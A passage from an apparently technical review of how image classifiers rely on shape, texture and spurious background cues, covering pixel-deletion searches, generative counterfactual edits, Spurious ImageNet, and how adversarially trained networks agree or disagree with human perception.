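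Blur during training can help too, but Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that contrast matters more. They imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25 by training networks on pictures that were blurred, low-contrast and faintly coloured at first, then gradually improved. One version of this training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. Another reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%). In a separate comparison, gradually increasing only the contrast gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone.

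A network with a high shape bias may still not process how the parts of a picture fit together. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose contents are arranged to form a larger abstract shape. Their most shape-biased network identified that shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14.3% for a network trained on stylised photographs. The network trained on stylised photographs has a high shape bias, but its activations still grouped the pictures mostly by scene. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compared 86 networks and found that the usual shape-versus-texture score doesn't fully explain how well they process the arrangement of whole objects.

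### Asking a model to look at the shape

A vision-language model passes an image encoder's output to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed such models the cue-conflict images and asked them to choose from 16 answers. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, above a standard ResNet-50's 22% but below people's 96%. GPT-4V's was 47.9%, a slight bias toward texture.

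Prompts lowered shape bias more than they raised it. With a neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68%. The researchers had another language model search for prompts that would push the score up or down, and the results ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the prompts may not work as well on new pictures. Similarly, when Geirhos and colleagues told human participants to ignore shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

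The encoder receives only the picture, so its output is the same for every prompt. The shift must come from how the language model uses that output, which therefore contains information about both shape and texture. For these models, the shape-bias score depends on both the model and the prompt.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that encoders trained with language guidance relied more on shape and less on texture when tested on a cue-conflict set made from small ImageNet pictures.

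Vision-language models do less well on removal tests. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 of them, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on photographs and drawings reduced to white silhouettes on black. On 100 ImageNet classes with distinctive outlines, the average accuracy of 16 openly available models fell from 41.4% to 6.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 84.6% to 17.1%. LLaVA 1.5 13B had favoured shape in Gavrikov and colleagues' test (64.1%) but fell from 27.3% to 2.5% here, so a model can prefer shape when shape and texture conflict and still do badly with the outline alone.

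Baranwal and colleagues call this drop a "Texture Bias Cliff" and describe it as universal, but their results are more mixed. Average accuracy barely changed on a set of thin objects (47.5% to 46.5%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 named Pokémon characters about as well from silhouettes (27.4%) as from full-colour pictures (27.6%).

Besides texture, a silhouette lacks colour, background and the contours inside the object, such as a dog's eyes or the edge of its ear. The silhouettes were at most 200 pixels across, which may have hidden fine parts of the outline. The researchers suggest also testing line drawings and greyscale versions. If accuracy recovered with line drawings, the missing contours would explain more of the drop than the missing texture.

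## Can generated images identify a particular shortcut?

Cue-conflict and removal tests measure how much a network uses a cue the researcher chose in advance, such as texture or outline. They are unlikely to reveal a cue nobody thought of, such as the bamboo behind a panda. To find such cues, researchers have deleted parts of pictures, edited pictures with image generators and searched a network's internal features for ones that respond to something other than the object. These methods produce candidates that need separate confirmation.

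### Deleting pixels until little is left

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident answer. Let f(x) be the probability a network gives its chosen class for picture x. Let x_S be the same picture with every pixel outside the set S replaced by the dataset's average value. The set is sufficient if

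f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where τ was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for ImageNet. The search runs backwards:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and measure the network's confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches τ.

This would take about 4 billion passes through the network for an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels, so the researchers used the gradient to rank the pixels and masked 100 at a time.

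On CIFAR-10, three networks needed an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of an image's pixels, or 22 to 26 of 1,024. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1%. Most of the ImageNet pixel subsets look like scattered dots, but some suggest a cue, such as the plate and table around a pizza, the bamboo near a panda or the sky behind a traffic light.

Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from only the 5% of pixels that the search had kept longest. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and 68.2% of the time when they saw half of the pixels. A ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of such 5% subsets, compared with 95.2% of full pictures.

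Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. They argue that the dots are real statistical patterns in the dataset, because the search never alters the pixels it keeps and new networks can learn from them.

### What retraining confirms

To show this, they trained new networks on only the selected pixels and evaluated them on test pictures reduced in the same way. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

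| Network, dataset and share of pixels kept | Full pictures | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The last column weakens the ImageNet result. Random pixels are spread over the whole picture, so a network can probably learn to see the object through them. Accuracy was 64.5% with random pixels, so 71.4% with the selected pixels is weak evidence that those pixels form a special, meaningless pattern. When an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the top five, Inception v3 did slightly better with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

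The CIFAR-10 gap is much larger, but the choice of pixels may reveal the first network's prediction. That network classified the whole picture and determined which pixels best supported the predicted class. Its predictions were right about 95% of the time, so a new network could do well just by learning to recognise which class a set of pixels was selected to support. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class rather than the true one, which stops the true labels of misclassified pictures from leaking, but the first network's mostly correct predictions can still leak.

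Two of their other results fit this explanation. A second ResNet18, trained on full pictures, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly. ResNet18s trained on the subsets classified only about 21% of full pictures correctly, which the researchers attribute to the difference between full pictures and the training set. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem because its test pictures were unmodified.

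The positions of the remaining pixels also depend on the algorithm. For one CIFAR-10 network, they clustered along the bottom edge because of how the search broke ties, and random tie-breaking moved them towards the centre. The gradient version of the search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. The search may therefore be partly responsible for the clustering along the borders of ImageNet pictures, which Carter and colleagues interpret as reliance on backgrounds. They correctly reply that every subset is sufficient, whichever algorithm found it, but a network that can classify a blank picture from a few border pixels may still rely on the panda when it is there. Deletion can suggest that bamboo is a cue, but photographs of bamboo without pandas would be better evidence of this.

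### Editing one attribute at a time

A counterfactual explanation is an image altered in a way people can describe, rather than by removing pixels, so that the classifier responds differently. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which produces these images with StyleGAN2, an image generator. Some of StyleGAN2's internal numbers, called style coordinates, each control a single visible attribute.

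A generator trained without the classifier may leave out details that matter to the classifier's output. One trained this way on retinal scans produced pictures that all fell into the "healthy" class. StylEx therefore trains the generator to rebuild real pictures and gives it the classifier's output for each one. It also adds a penalty, D_KL[C(x′)‖C(x)], which grows as the classifier's output for the rebuilt picture x′ departs from its output for the original x.

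A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that raise the score of a given class:

1. Move every coordinate up and down in each picture and record the change in the class's logit.
2. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
3. Set aside the pictures in which that change had a large effect.
4. Repeat with the remaining pictures.

Changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's output for all retinal scans, 93.9% of faces in a test of perceived age, and 66.7% of pictures of wild cats. For cats and dogs the figure was 25.0%, and it took 40 attributes to reach 94%. People who had seen two examples of an attribute changing could identify the same change in another picture 92% to 98% of the time. Everyone who described the top attribute for perceived age used the word "glasses".

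Glasses are a plausible shortcut for age, since they are common among older people but do not make someone old. These tests show that people can recognise the attribute and that the classifier responds to the edited pictures, but not that real glasses have the same effect. StylEx trains its generator to reproduce the classifier's output, so the generator could learn to add a faint pattern that the classifier responds to along with the glasses. Testing the classifier on photographs of the same people with and without glasses could rule this out.

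### Editing with a diffusion model

StylEx needs a newly trained generator for each classifier. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, avoided this by using Stable Diffusion, a ready-made text-to-image model. With a sampler that adds no randomness along the way, the starting noise and the text codes fully determine the finished picture. The researchers can therefore pass the classifier's gradient back through the whole process and adjust the noise and codes. In simplified form, they maximise

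log p(y | x) − w‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²,

where x̂ is the original photograph, y the desired class and w a weight. S is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalises changes to the background, so mainly the object changes. In a user study with 30 pairs of pictures, people rated 76.0% of the results as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier diffusion method.

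To look for shortcuts, Augustin and colleagues reversed the mask. They penalised changes to the object and let the background change, while raising or lowering the activation of one internal unit. This added or removed sand for a unit linked to "fiddler crab", and dry grass for one linked to "prairie chicken". The changes barely affected the animals but greatly altered the network's confidence in the class. An earlier method that adjusted pixels directly had activated the same units more strongly, but it produced artificial patterns and mostly lowered confidence in the class. The generator was useful because it showed the unit's response as a visible feature, such as sand, that a person could name and test.

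The same method can search for pictures that one classifier assigns to a class and another does not. With a version of CLIP that classifies by matching pictures to class names, the method produced a spoon on a wooden table that CLIP called a "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge that CLIP called a "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues then found the same errors in real photographs matching these descriptions, so the errors don't depend on anything Stable Diffusion added. CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". The researchers attribute the errors to the wording of the class names, so the errors probably don't come from cues learned from backgrounds.

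### Searching all of ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for what they call harmful spurious features, which are cues that are enough to make a network choose a class when the class's object is absent.

They started with the 2,048 activations φ(x) from which a robust ResNet-50 computes its logits. For class k with weights w_k, the product ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x) lists how much each activation adds to the logit. Principal component analysis finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which these lists vary most among the class's training photographs. The contribution of direction l to the logit is

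αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, vₗ⟩,

where ψ̄_k is the class average and 1 is a list of ones. The logit is exactly the sum of these contributions plus a constant, so if one direction tracks bird feeders, αₗ measures how much a feeder adds to the score for "hummingbird".

For each of the leading 128 directions, the researchers started with a plain grey picture and changed it to raise αₗ, staying within an L2 distance of 30. They kept the ten directions whose pictures gave the highest confidence in the class. A person then marked a direction as spurious if its generated picture mainly showed something other than the class's object, the five training photographs with the highest αₗ all contained that thing, and heatmaps placed the activation mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

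To confirm the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show a cue without the object. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They score a network by the probability that a photograph of the real object gets a higher class probability than a photograph of only the cue. A perfect network would score 1, and one that could not tell the two kinds of photograph apart would score 0.5. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, a standard ConvNeXt-L 0.803 and a vision transformer 0.850. The same type of transformer reached 0.917 after training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset in which some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, are classes of their own.

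A network can score well and still make many errors. One network scored 0.93 for "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". Its score was high because it gave the label with more confidence when a photograph did contain a quill.

The dataset also overstates how often a cue misleads networks, because it includes only photographs that misled at least two of four chosen networks. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, and its features were used to rank the candidate photographs, which partly explains its low score. However, a different robust ResNet-50 that was not used in the selection scored only 0.651.

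### From a bird feeder to a confirmed shortcut

For example, about 15% of the training photographs for the class "hummingbird" clearly show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The second-largest direction of variation corresponded to these feeders. When Neuhaus and colleagues changed a grey picture to increase this direction's contribution, a feeder appeared but no hummingbird.

They then ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by the same contribution and examined the top 625 that the robust network classified as "hummingbird". They kept 77 that contained no hummingbird but that all four networks labelled "hummingbird". Many showed red flowers because OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers added photographs of feeders from Flickr. Two of the printed examples show bees on a feeder, which all four networks labelled "hummingbird" even though "bee"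 is an ImageNet class. Compared with a photograph of a hummingbird, these unaltered photographs are invariance-based adversarial examples for the chosen class.

The networks' errors had helped to select the earlier photographs, so Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten more photographs of feeders without using any network to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the ten "hummingbird" and gave that class an average probability of 0.57.

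Finally, they changed only the network's logit, subtracting the positive contributions, max(αₗ, 0), of the directions marked as spurious. The number of feeders labelled "hummingbird" fell from six to three, and the average probability fell from 0.57 to 0.13. Doing this for all classes lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs only from 57.4% to 56.8%, so the correction did not simply damage the network.

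Together, the unselected photographs and the correction strongly suggest that this network uses feeders as evidence for hummingbirds, but they do not show that it needs a feeder to recognise one. Most of the training photographs contain no feeder, and Neuhaus and colleagues think that the network has learned the bird's real features too. They contrast this with "puck", a label that one strong network gave to every photograph of ice hockey without a visible puck. They conclude that this network had never learned the object at all.

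It is also clearer that the cue affects the network's answer than what the cue is. Hummingbird feeders often have red parts that imitate flowers, and the network also answered "hummingbird" for photographs of red flowers alone. It may respond to something like red petals rather than to feeders themselves.

### When one edit changes two things

A generator can make this kind of confusion worse. Suppose a network's score for "hummingbird" is

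score = 2 × bird + 2 × red flowers + 0 × feeder,

where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A researcher asks a generator to add a feeder to a photograph of an empty garden, and the generator also adds red flowers because the two often appear together. The score rises from 0 to 2, and the researcher concludes that the network uses feeders.

| Added to the garden | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
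| Feeder only | 0 |
| Red flowers only | 2 |
| Feeder and red flowers | 2 |

The edit compares only the first and last rows. The middle rows show that the flowers were responsible, but a generator trained on few images of feeders without red parts may not be able to produce the images for those rows reliably.

*Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such entanglement. ImageNet's photographs of tench often show the angler as well as the fish. When the researchers altered a diffusion model's internal code for one of these photographs, the angler changed while the fish stayed almost the same, so the model's representation of a tench picture includes the person holding the fish. If a researcher used such a model to make another fish look more like a tench, it might add an angler too, and the researcher could not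 tell from a higher "tench" score which change caused it.

In DiG-IN, some of the visible change comes from Stable Diffusion before the classifier has any influence. To turn one class into another, the method first replaces the class name in a text description and generates a new picture. In one example, this step changed a Walker hound into a dog, but the classifier gave "redbone", another breed, a probability of 0.00. Only the later optimisation raised the probability to 0.99. Comparing the two generated pictures would therefore be more informative about the classifier than comparing the final picture with the original photograph.

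Masks only partly solve the problem. Using one to preserve a crab while the background changes rules out most changes to the crab, but adding sand may also change the light and colours. Augustin and colleagues also measured where four background units and four object units were active in the edited pictures. Between 77% and 86% of the background units' activation lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the object units. They note that the method inflates both sets of figures, because it can activate a unit only by changing the background.

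A single edit may also miss other cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends producing several different counterfactuals for each picture, so that together they reveal all the features the classifier uses.

### Planting a cue to test the method

Real photographs can confirm a proposed cue, but they can't show how many cues a method has missed. Neuhaus and colleagues compared their results with an earlier search of ImageNet, which had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in their dataset. The earlier search had found more cues overall (630, against 322), but it used looser criteria. Two careful searches of the same dataset can evidently produce quite different lists, and nobody has a complete list to check them against.

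Researchers can test a method for discovering shortcuts by planting a cue that it should find. They could add a small yellow square to the training photographs of one class, train a network and confirm that adding the square to other photographs changes the network's answer. The confirmation is necessary because the network may not have learned to use the square. The method passes if it identifies the square without any prior information about it. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell stars from moons had a planted shortcut of this kind, the position of the shape.

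The test also needs networks trained without the cue. Suppose a method reports "feeder" for 9 of 10 networks trained on photographs with feeders, but also for 6 of 10 networks trained on photographs without them. Many of the reports probably reflect what the generator associates with hummingbirds, so the 90% success rate overstates how well the method detects the cue. A yellow square on every photograph is also much easier to find than a feeder that is fully visible in 15% of them and usually appears with red flowers. A demanding test would include cues that are as rare as the feeder and appear as often with other cues.

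*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes attributes a vision model might rely on, runs experiments and revises its hypothesis when the results contradict it. The agent found previously unreported dependencies in widely used pretrained models. The paper also provides a benchmark for comparing such methods. Before accepting a conclusion, the agent checks it against the model's behaviour. This should catch many wrong guesses, but only if the test pictures separate the possible causes. If every picture with a feeder also contains red flowers, "feeder" and "red flowers" predict the same scores, so the wrong explanation passes the check.

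## Does adversarial training make a classifier rely on what people see?

The ResNet-50 that labelled bird feeders "hummingbird" had been adversarially trained, so adversarial training evidently doesn't stop a network from using a visible cue that accompanies the object. It should discourage reliance on patterns too faint for people to notice, because it penalises the network when a small change to the image can reverse its answer. Some experiments suggest that adversarially trained networks also respond to many of the features people use. In other experiments, such networks ignored changes that anyone could see, or confidently disagreed with people about what a picture showed.

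### Matching the features of a robust network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, adjusted a starting photograph until its activations at the second-to-last layer came close to those for a reference photograph, in both standard and robust ResNet-50s. As in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with matched pictures, the result for a standard network often still looked like the starting photograph, while the result for a robust network looked like the reference. This held for the robust network whichever picture the search started from, and even when the reference belonged to a class outside the training set.

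The researchers then limited how much the image could change. A small change brought the standard network's activations close to those for the reference image. In the robust network, the match stayed poor until the limit was much larger than the changes used in adversarial training, so the training also affects how the network responds to changes well beyond that size. Even when the limit was too tight for a good match, some features of the reference image appeared in the changed image.

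Engstrom and colleagues suggest that two images may need to show similar things to get similar activations from a robust network. Nanda and colleagues found evidence against this. They searched adversarially for images that matched a reference image's activations at the same layer of a robust ResNet-50, and most of the matches they found were closer to the starting noise than to the reference image, as measured by LPIPS. Ordinary gradient descent tends to find recognisable matches for a robust network, but other matches apparently exist.

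### Changes that people notice

If a network relies on what people see, a change to a picture that alters the network's answer should also alter people's answers. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* tests this on a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained against L2 changes of up to 1, 3 and 10. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" or "crab". The changes had an L2 size of at most 30. Random noise up to that size barely affects people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

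In the first experiment, the changes only had to move the network's answer away from the correct category. At a size of 30, changes designed with the network trained at 3 stopped people from reporting the correct category about 90% of the time, while changes designed with the standard network had hardly any effect. In the second experiment, the changes moved the network's answer towards a chosen category, and people then reported that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the chosen category, within the same size limit, had no effect, so the changes designed with the robust network were unusually efficient at altering what people see.

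Having people choose among nine categories probably makes the effect look somewhat stronger than it is, because a hint of feathers may be enough to choose "bird" from a short list. When the search started from noise, people chose the intended category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing.

People needed image changes about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers shifted as often. Changes made using networks adversarially trained with an L∞ limit were also significantly worse at steering people's answers than those made using networks trained with an L2 limit.

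### Helping people recognise objects

The same technique can make a picture easier to recognize. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) changed photographs of animals to raise a robust ResNet-50's logit for the correct class. They showed each picture for 17 milliseconds and asked 62 people to choose from 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% for the original photographs to 84% for those with changes of size 20. Three conventional ways of improving light and contrast had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more on average. The comparison is a little unfair because only the network's method used the correct label, but the network did turn that label into visible changes that helped people recognize the animal.

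The logit also helped predict which pictures people would find hard. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect human answer, the picture that got the correct answer had the higher logit about 72% of the time (chance is 50%).

Talbot and colleagues then taught people unfamiliar categories. The training pictures were easy and strongly enhanced at first, and gradually became ordinary. The final test used only unaltered pictures. Accuracy on four species of moth was 60%, compared with 47% for people who had trained on ordinary pictures throughout. On four kinds of skin lesion, it was 47%, compared with 38%. Guessing gives 25% in both tasks. Enhancing the pictures without selecting easy ones still raised accuracy to 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions.

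This is better evidence than the recognition test, because people could benefit only if the exaggerated features also occur in real moths and lesions. In one moth species, for example, the enhancement enlarged the wing spots. But strong enhancement made all benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how much real moles vary.

Both studies began with a change that affects a network and tested whether it also affects people, so neither could reveal a change that people see but that does not affect the network.

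### How varied are the pictures in one class?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for such blind spots in 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they started from many random noise pictures and changed each one until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They measured the variety of the results with the participation ratio,

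d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the pictures along their jth principal direction. If all the variation lies along one direction, d is 1. If it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072.

Real photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10, compared with about 3,060 for the standard network's pictures and about 250 for those of the most robust networks. Nearly all the pictures looked like noise. The few recognisable animals, such as a deer, a dog and a horse, all came from the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest ratios.

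The ratio describes the pictures that the search returned. Salvatore and colleagues interpret it as the dimension of the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. But that set has the full 3,072 dimensions for any classifier whose probabilities vary continuously, even a perfect one, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. Pure noise has a ratio of about 3,072, so if a small step turns noise into a confident "cat", the results are still mostly noise and their ratio must be high. Much of the standard network's ratio therefore reflects how close its "cat" pictures lie to the starting noise.

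The drop to 250 is still informative, because the search had to replace much of the noise with structure to get the intended output from the robust networks. However, people usually could not recognise that structure.

### When the size limit is too generous

Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer after every change within a size limit. Tramèr and colleagues show why no choice of limit can guarantee the right behaviour everywhere. For a picture x of class y, let

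ε*(x) = min{‖Δ‖ : people see a class other than y in x + Δ}.

This is the size of the smallest change that turns the picture into a picture of something else. Suppose the distance measure doesn't match human judgement at x, so another picture of class y is farther from x than the nearest picture of a different class. There are then two possibilities:

- If the limit is below ε*(x), the distant picture of class y lies outside it. The training gives no guarantee for that picture, so the network may misclassify it.
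- If the limit is above ε*(x), it includes the nearby picture of the other class. A network that meets the training objective must label that picture y, which makes it an invariance-based adversarial example.

In one example, a change of L2 size 19 turns a goldfinch into a pineapple. A network whose classification stayed the same under every change of that size would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. But training with a smaller limit doesn't guarantee that a network will still recognize the goldfinch under random noise of size 19, although people can.

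The proof applies to the training objective, not to every network. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither error, but it would fail the objective at the larger limit because it would correctly change its answer for the pineapple.

A classifier can be robust because it ignores too much. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most small L∞ changes then have no effect. But if someone adds strokes to a "1" with a brightness just below 0.5, people see a "4", while the classifier still processes the original "1" because the first step removes the strokes.

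The usual sensitivity-based attacks would not reveal this fault. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this, again with classifiers that separate two spheres while ignoring some coordinates. Sensitivity-based attacks succeed only on points from the outer sphere, and invariance-based attacks only on points from the inner one. Someone who tested inner points with only sensitivity-based attacks would conclude that the classifier was perfectly robust there.

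### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested real networks on MNIST, where adversarial training can withstand unusually large changes. Their attack doesn't use a classifier. For each test digit, it does the following:

1. Take all training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly, since people would still give them the same labels.
3. Find the result closest to the test digit. For L∞ attacks, the search considers only certain classes, such as "7" or "4" for a "1".
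4. Change the test digit towards it.

The L0 version of the attack, which counts changed pixels, also groups these pixels into clusters and keeps only the clusters needed to produce a convincing new digit. Successful changes affected an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. The L∞ version moves every pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.4, an erased white stroke is still at 0.6, while a new stroke on black reaches only 0.4. This probably explains why the attack works best for pairs such as "1" and "7", where it mainly has to add a stroke.

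Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of people agreed on a new label. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and the L∞ attack succeeded on 21 at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and people changed their label for 88% of these at 0.4.

The table's first column gives the share of test digits for which a network kept the correct label under an ordinary L∞ attack of size 0.4. The other columns show how often the network agreed with people's new label when the automated attack had changed the label people gave the image.

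| Network | Withstands ordinary attack, L∞ 0.4 | Agrees with people, L∞ 0.4 | Agrees with people, L∞ 0.3 | Agrees with people, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 51% | 33% | 80% |
| Binary-ABS | 60% | 8% | 0% | 47% |
| ABS | 0% | 18% | 14% | 58% |
| Trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 | 7% | 16% | 0% | 56% |
| Trained against L2 changes of 2 | 0% | 19% | 5% | 27% |

Binary-ABS, which turns pixels black or white before classifying them, was the most robust at 0.4, and its answers agreed with people's least often. Agreement was lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change that still convinces people is less likely to change the network's answer. The L∞ percentages are based on only a few dozen digits, so small differences between networks mean little.

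The networks in the table also differ in design, which could explain part of the gap. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained networks of one design with a range of limits. The larger the limit, the less the networks agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended network did. The theoretical argument doesn't cover this result, because changes that small would rarely turn one digit into another.

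The clearest failure was in a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could alter the network's correct label. The proof holds, but some of those changes make the original label wrong. On the handmade digits, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. For the automated attack, the paper gives the agreement as 60% in its introduction and 63% in its main text. The 63% figure fits the human results better, because people changed their label for 37 of the 100 digits, so a network that kept every original label would agree with them on about 63.

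### Features that are too robust

A network that ignores such visible changes can still be accurate on ordinary test digits, so something else in the pictures must predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues call these cues overly robust features and describe them with a simple model. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a picture consist of d + 2 numbers:

- x₁ = z/2;
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise;
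- x₃ and all later numbers come from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

People label each picture by the sign of x₁. The larger the number k, the more weakly the other features correlate with that label. Among all the pictures that people could label, k is large. If k = 100, x₂ has the same sign as the label only 50.5% of the time. Dataset makers remove unusual pictures, so in a dataset k = 1 + α for some small α. If α = 0.02, x₂ has the same sign as the label 99% of the time.

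An L∞ change of 0.6 can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, which flips its sign and changes what people see. The same change can only lower x₂ from 1 to 0.4, so its sign stays the same. If adversarial training allows changes of up to 0.99, x₁ becomes useless and the network does best by relying on x₂. It then keeps the dataset's label about 99% of the time under attack, but it does so without relying on what people see. The remaining d numbers represent non-robust features, and changing each by 2/√d can reverse the faint evidence they give.

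In MNIST, a plausible example of x₂ is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8 because MNIST's digits are uniform, but it should be a poor predictor for handwriting in general, since people write with thick and thin pens. Changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 cannot affect the count much, because black pixels stay below 0.5 and white ones stay above it.

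One possible remedy, based on the model, is to train on pictures in which the misleading features vary. When Tramèr and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Networks trained with large perturbation limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### Pictures that divide two networks

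On photographs, people can't easily make small edits that turn one object into another, so researchers have tried a different test. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, search for pictures on which two networks confidently disagree. For networks A and B and classes a and b, a simple version of the score they maximise is

c(x) = min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)}.

The score is high only if A is confident of class a and B is confident of class b. At least one of them must then be wrong, whatever the picture shows, so the search doesn't have to assume a correct label. People can supply the label afterwards.

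In two experiments with 90 people in total, Golan and colleagues measured how well networks predicted human judgements of such pictures and of ordinary test pictures. On CIFAR-10, two robust networks did better than three standard ones, and only a network that had also learned to model the pictures themselves did better than the robust ones. On MNIST, a network trained with an L2 limit ranked fourth of nine, and one trained with an L∞ limit did significantly worse. No network predicted people's judgements as well as other people did.

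ABS was the best network on MNIST, although its labels had matched people's on only 18% of the altered digits in Tramèr and colleagues' test at 0.4. So a network can be the best available model of people's judgements over a wide range of pictures and still be insensitive to important changes to an ordinary digit.

Many of the pictures in these experiments showed nothing recognisable, especially when they divided two standard networks. A classifier has no good answer for such a picture, so its mistake says little about where it draws the line between two real classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided most of this problem by using BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, as a generative prior. They adjusted the generator's input with CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm behind Stretch-and-Squeeze, to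 minimise

−log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x).

They used four robust ImageNet networks, trained against L∞ changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, and eight classes, including "lion", "golden retriever" and "race car". For each pair of networks and each way of assigning them two different classes, they kept the three pictures that divided the networks most, 1,008 in all. Sixty people chose between the two classes and rated their confidence, with ten people judging each picture.

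| Comparison with people's answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, on pictures made to divide it from another network | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, likewise | 50.8% |
| Swin-L, likewise | 49.3% |
| ViT-B, likewise | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |

Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so ambiguity alone does not explain the disagreement. A finer measure that took confidence into account showed a weak relation with people's answers for the two convolutional networks and no significant relation for the two transformers.

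### Did the selection force the result?

Adversarial training makes a classifier rely partly on what people see. For each picture, two networks give different answers and people choose between them, so every human answer agrees with exactly one network. Because each network appears in the same number of pictures, the four scores must average about 50%, however good the networks are.

The design still allowed individual networks to score above or below chance. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who followed one network's preferences but disagreed with each other about as much as the real participants did. That network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, depending on which of the four networks they used. The other three would have had to average about 38%.

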